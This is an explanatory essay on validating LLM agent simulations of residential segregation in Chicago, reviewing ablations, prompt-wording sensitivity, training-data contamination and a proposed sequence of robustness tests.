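Zhang and colleagues write that the groups' different preferences arose "without any hand-coded preference rule". This is correct in the narrow sense that no line of the program makes a household leave when its own group falls below a certain share. The LLM weighs several considerations at once and can choose a very safe neighbourhood despite a poor racial match. The two rules that used the archetypes' numbers overshot, so the LLM must have combined the information differently.

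But the ideal own-group shares and the archetype weights are preferences too, and the researchers supplied them. The explanations quoted as evidence refer to these numbers. One White family's reason is "White residents below preferred threshold", and a Black family finds the Black share of a tract "below their ideal". When Asian households prioritize schools, they may simply be following their weights.

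Zhao and colleagues ask modellers to state whether a prompt forces the right output or deliberately represents something in the real world. Zhang and colleagues could reasonably say that the ideal shares represent something real, because they come from research on actual people. Their claim would then be that an LLM can turn published preferences into a plausible pattern of moves, which is useful but weaker than claiming that the LLM produced the preferences.

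The missing ablation would keep each household's race and the tract's racial composition in the prompt but delete the ideal shares and weights. If segregation still returned to about the right level, the LLM would have supplied the preferences. If the index drifted, the deleted numbers would have been mostly responsible for the original result. A similar run without the own-race ceilings would show how much they affect the stopping point.

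### Do group labels alone change segregation?

*Social Context Matters* describes an experiment in which the LLM did have to supply the preferences. It used a grid of 225 squares with 50 agents, 25 from each of two groups, and had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B decide who moved. The two groups were described in five ways:

| Groups | Share of neighbouring pairs from the same group |
|---|---|
| High and low income | 0.543 |
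| Red and blue | 0.679 |
| Asian and Hispanic | 0.821 |
| White and Black | 0.823 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.928 |

A value of 0.5 means the groups are fully mixed. The movement rules were the same each time, so the differences must come from how the LLM responded to the prompts. This supports part of Zhang and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that an LLM will sort households by race even without a stated threshold.

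The experiment changes the wording of the prompt along with the labels, though, and the wording alone could have changed the result. The political prompt asks agents to consider their comfort with neighbours who may have "different worldviews", the racial prompt asks whether they would feel welcome, and the income prompt mentions property values and amenities. A proper test would use the same sentence for all five pairs and change only the labels, as in a counterfactual swap.

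The comparison with real cities is also weak. The paper says that a count of isolated agents, about 40 in the racial and ethnic versions, fits American segregation indices such as a Black–White dissimilarity of 59.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the count and the index measure different things. In the political version the average count is 61.6, although the grid has only 50 agents, so either the count or its description must be wrong. The low segregation by income is unsurprising, because the grid has no rents or house prices to keep poorer households out of expensive areas.

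### Do agents follow the intended instructions?

Another possibility is that the LLM isn't doing what the prompt describes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this, using a task with a known answer. In the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion, each agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbours, ignoring any that are too far from its own. The researchers ran this model with 20 agents, described its state to Llama 2 in words at every step, and compared the LLM's next opinions with the correct ones. They restarted from the correct state each time, so one mistake couldn't lead to others.

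With every agent connected to every other, the original prompts put the opinion on the wrong side of the debate 11.8% of the time. A small wording change raised this error rate to 44.0%, and asking directly for a score, instead of for the side and then the strength, raised it to 49.3%. The 44.0% was the highest error rate the wording change produced. In three sparser networks, it raised the rate from 9–16% to 18–26%.

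Both changes affected only the last step, in which the LLM converts a written opinion into a number. The simulated people could have been reasoning as before while the program misread their answers, and no one could have detected this from the final opinions alone. The Chicago households are less prone to this problem because they return a fixed action, either to stay or to move to a named tract.

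Models newer than Llama 2 can be just as sensitive to prompt formatting. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the same personality, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The effect was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the layout of the agents' memories made little difference.

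As with the flu prompt's wording, nobody could have predicted these effects without running the variations. The Chicago results come only from DeepSeek-V3, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2's stability in one game doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is stable when it chooses homes.

### What the LLM may already know

A match with real data is weaker evidence if the LLM's training data included that data or a discussion of it. Chicago is a particularly difficult case because researchers have written about its segregation for a century. If a prompt contains recognisable place names, the LLM may place a Black household on the South Side because its training data described Black Chicagoans living there. Replacing the names with codes would remove the most obvious clue. A researcher can also ask the LLM for the racial composition of each tract from its name alone and check how often the answers are correct.

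Models may also recognise the experiment itself. An LLM that recognises Schelling's model, for example, may produce segregation because that is the expected result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulation studies, tested whether six recent LLMs could identify the purpose of each simulation from its instructions. They were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. Most of the recent models usually recognised classic economic games, but in a small group of studies on crowds and spatial patterns, each simulation was recognised by fewer than half of them.

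The surest protection is to predict something that happened after the LLM's training ended. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that such tests are still rare, as are direct checks for overlap with training data. Zhang and colleagues ran one, separate from the Chicago study, in which simulated households estimated official consumer-confidence indices month by month, using only information available at the time. Some of those months came after the LLM's training data ended.

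Even then, the results need to be compared with a simple baseline. From September 2025 to June 2026, the simulated US index was off by an average of 2.1 points, according to the published figures. Repeating the previous month's official figure would have given an average error of 2.0 points. These ten months are a small part of a 75-month study, but they show that a prediction can avoid memorised data and still add little.

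### A sequence of tests

1. **Record the starting score.** Calculate every measure before the agents act, including the match for individual tracts. Only the change from that score counts as the simulation's contribution.
2. **Run simple rules first.** Include one in which nobody moves, one with a single threshold, and one that uses every number in the profiles. Give all of them the same limits as the LLM.
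3. **Remove one demographic field at a time.** For Chicago that means race, income, family type and neighbourhood type. Then shuffle each field between agents, which keeps the form of the prompt and the citywide totals but breaks the link to the household. Remove any stated preferences separately from the labels. Four deletions and a control, with five seeds each, would take about 6.9 million calls for the whole city, so it makes sense to start with a smaller area.
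4. **Vary the wording and the LLM.** Rewrite the profile in another format, reorder the instructions and use models from several companies. Blando and colleagues use a program that keeps adding runs until the estimate is as precise as the researcher requires, which is better than choosing five runs in advance.
5. **Look for settings that would fix a poor fit.** *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) recommends testing a model across all its reasonable settings, to learn whether a mismatch comes from the settings or from the design. In Chicago, this would show whether higher rates of moving close the rest of the Black–White gap without spoiling the other indices.
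6. **Keep some outcomes out of calibration.** The Chicago study took its archetypes, its starting map and its target from the same census. The 2020 census or another city would be a stronger test. In a separate study of German car sales, Zhang and colleagues matched brands' market shares to within 0.44 percentage points on average, but they had used the real shares to adjust the simulated ones. They rightly call the result a reconstruction and not a forecast.
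7. **Compare individual decisions as well as totals.** As *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out, agreement in the totals doesn't show that the individual decisions behind them are right. In the Chicago simulation, between 60% and 76% of moves took a household to a tract with a larger share of its own group. A survey of real movers could show whether that is realistic.
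8. **Test on data from after the LLM's training ended,** and compare the result with a simple forecast.

### Which claims the tests support

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. They require the least testing for a simulation that only suggests ideas, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that guides policy. They also distinguish changes that should affect the results from changes that shouldn't. For example, if segregation in the simulation depends on the city's racial make-up, that limits where the finding applies, but if it depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, the finding is an artefact of the program.

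Applied to Chicago, this gives:

| Claim | Tests needed | Position of the Chicago study |
|---|---|---|
| LLM households with published preferences can partly restore a disturbed pattern | Several runs, prompts and LLMs | Supported for one LLM |
| Racial information drives the recovery in the simulation | Ablations with matched controls | Supported |
| The LLM supplies realistic racial preferences | A run without the ideal shares and weights, and data on real moves | Untested |
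| The simulation can predict how segregation will change | Later data or another city, and a simple forecast for comparison | Untested |
| A housing or transport policy would reduce segregation by a certain amount | All of the above, and a match with the effect of a real policy | Untested |

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the model for housing and transport policy. They accept that comparing a simulated city with and without a policy shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence. A city that has already built a rail line or changed its housing rules could provide some of that evidence. A researcher could start the simulation with the population from before the change, introduce the policy, and compare the simulated moves with residents' actual moves.
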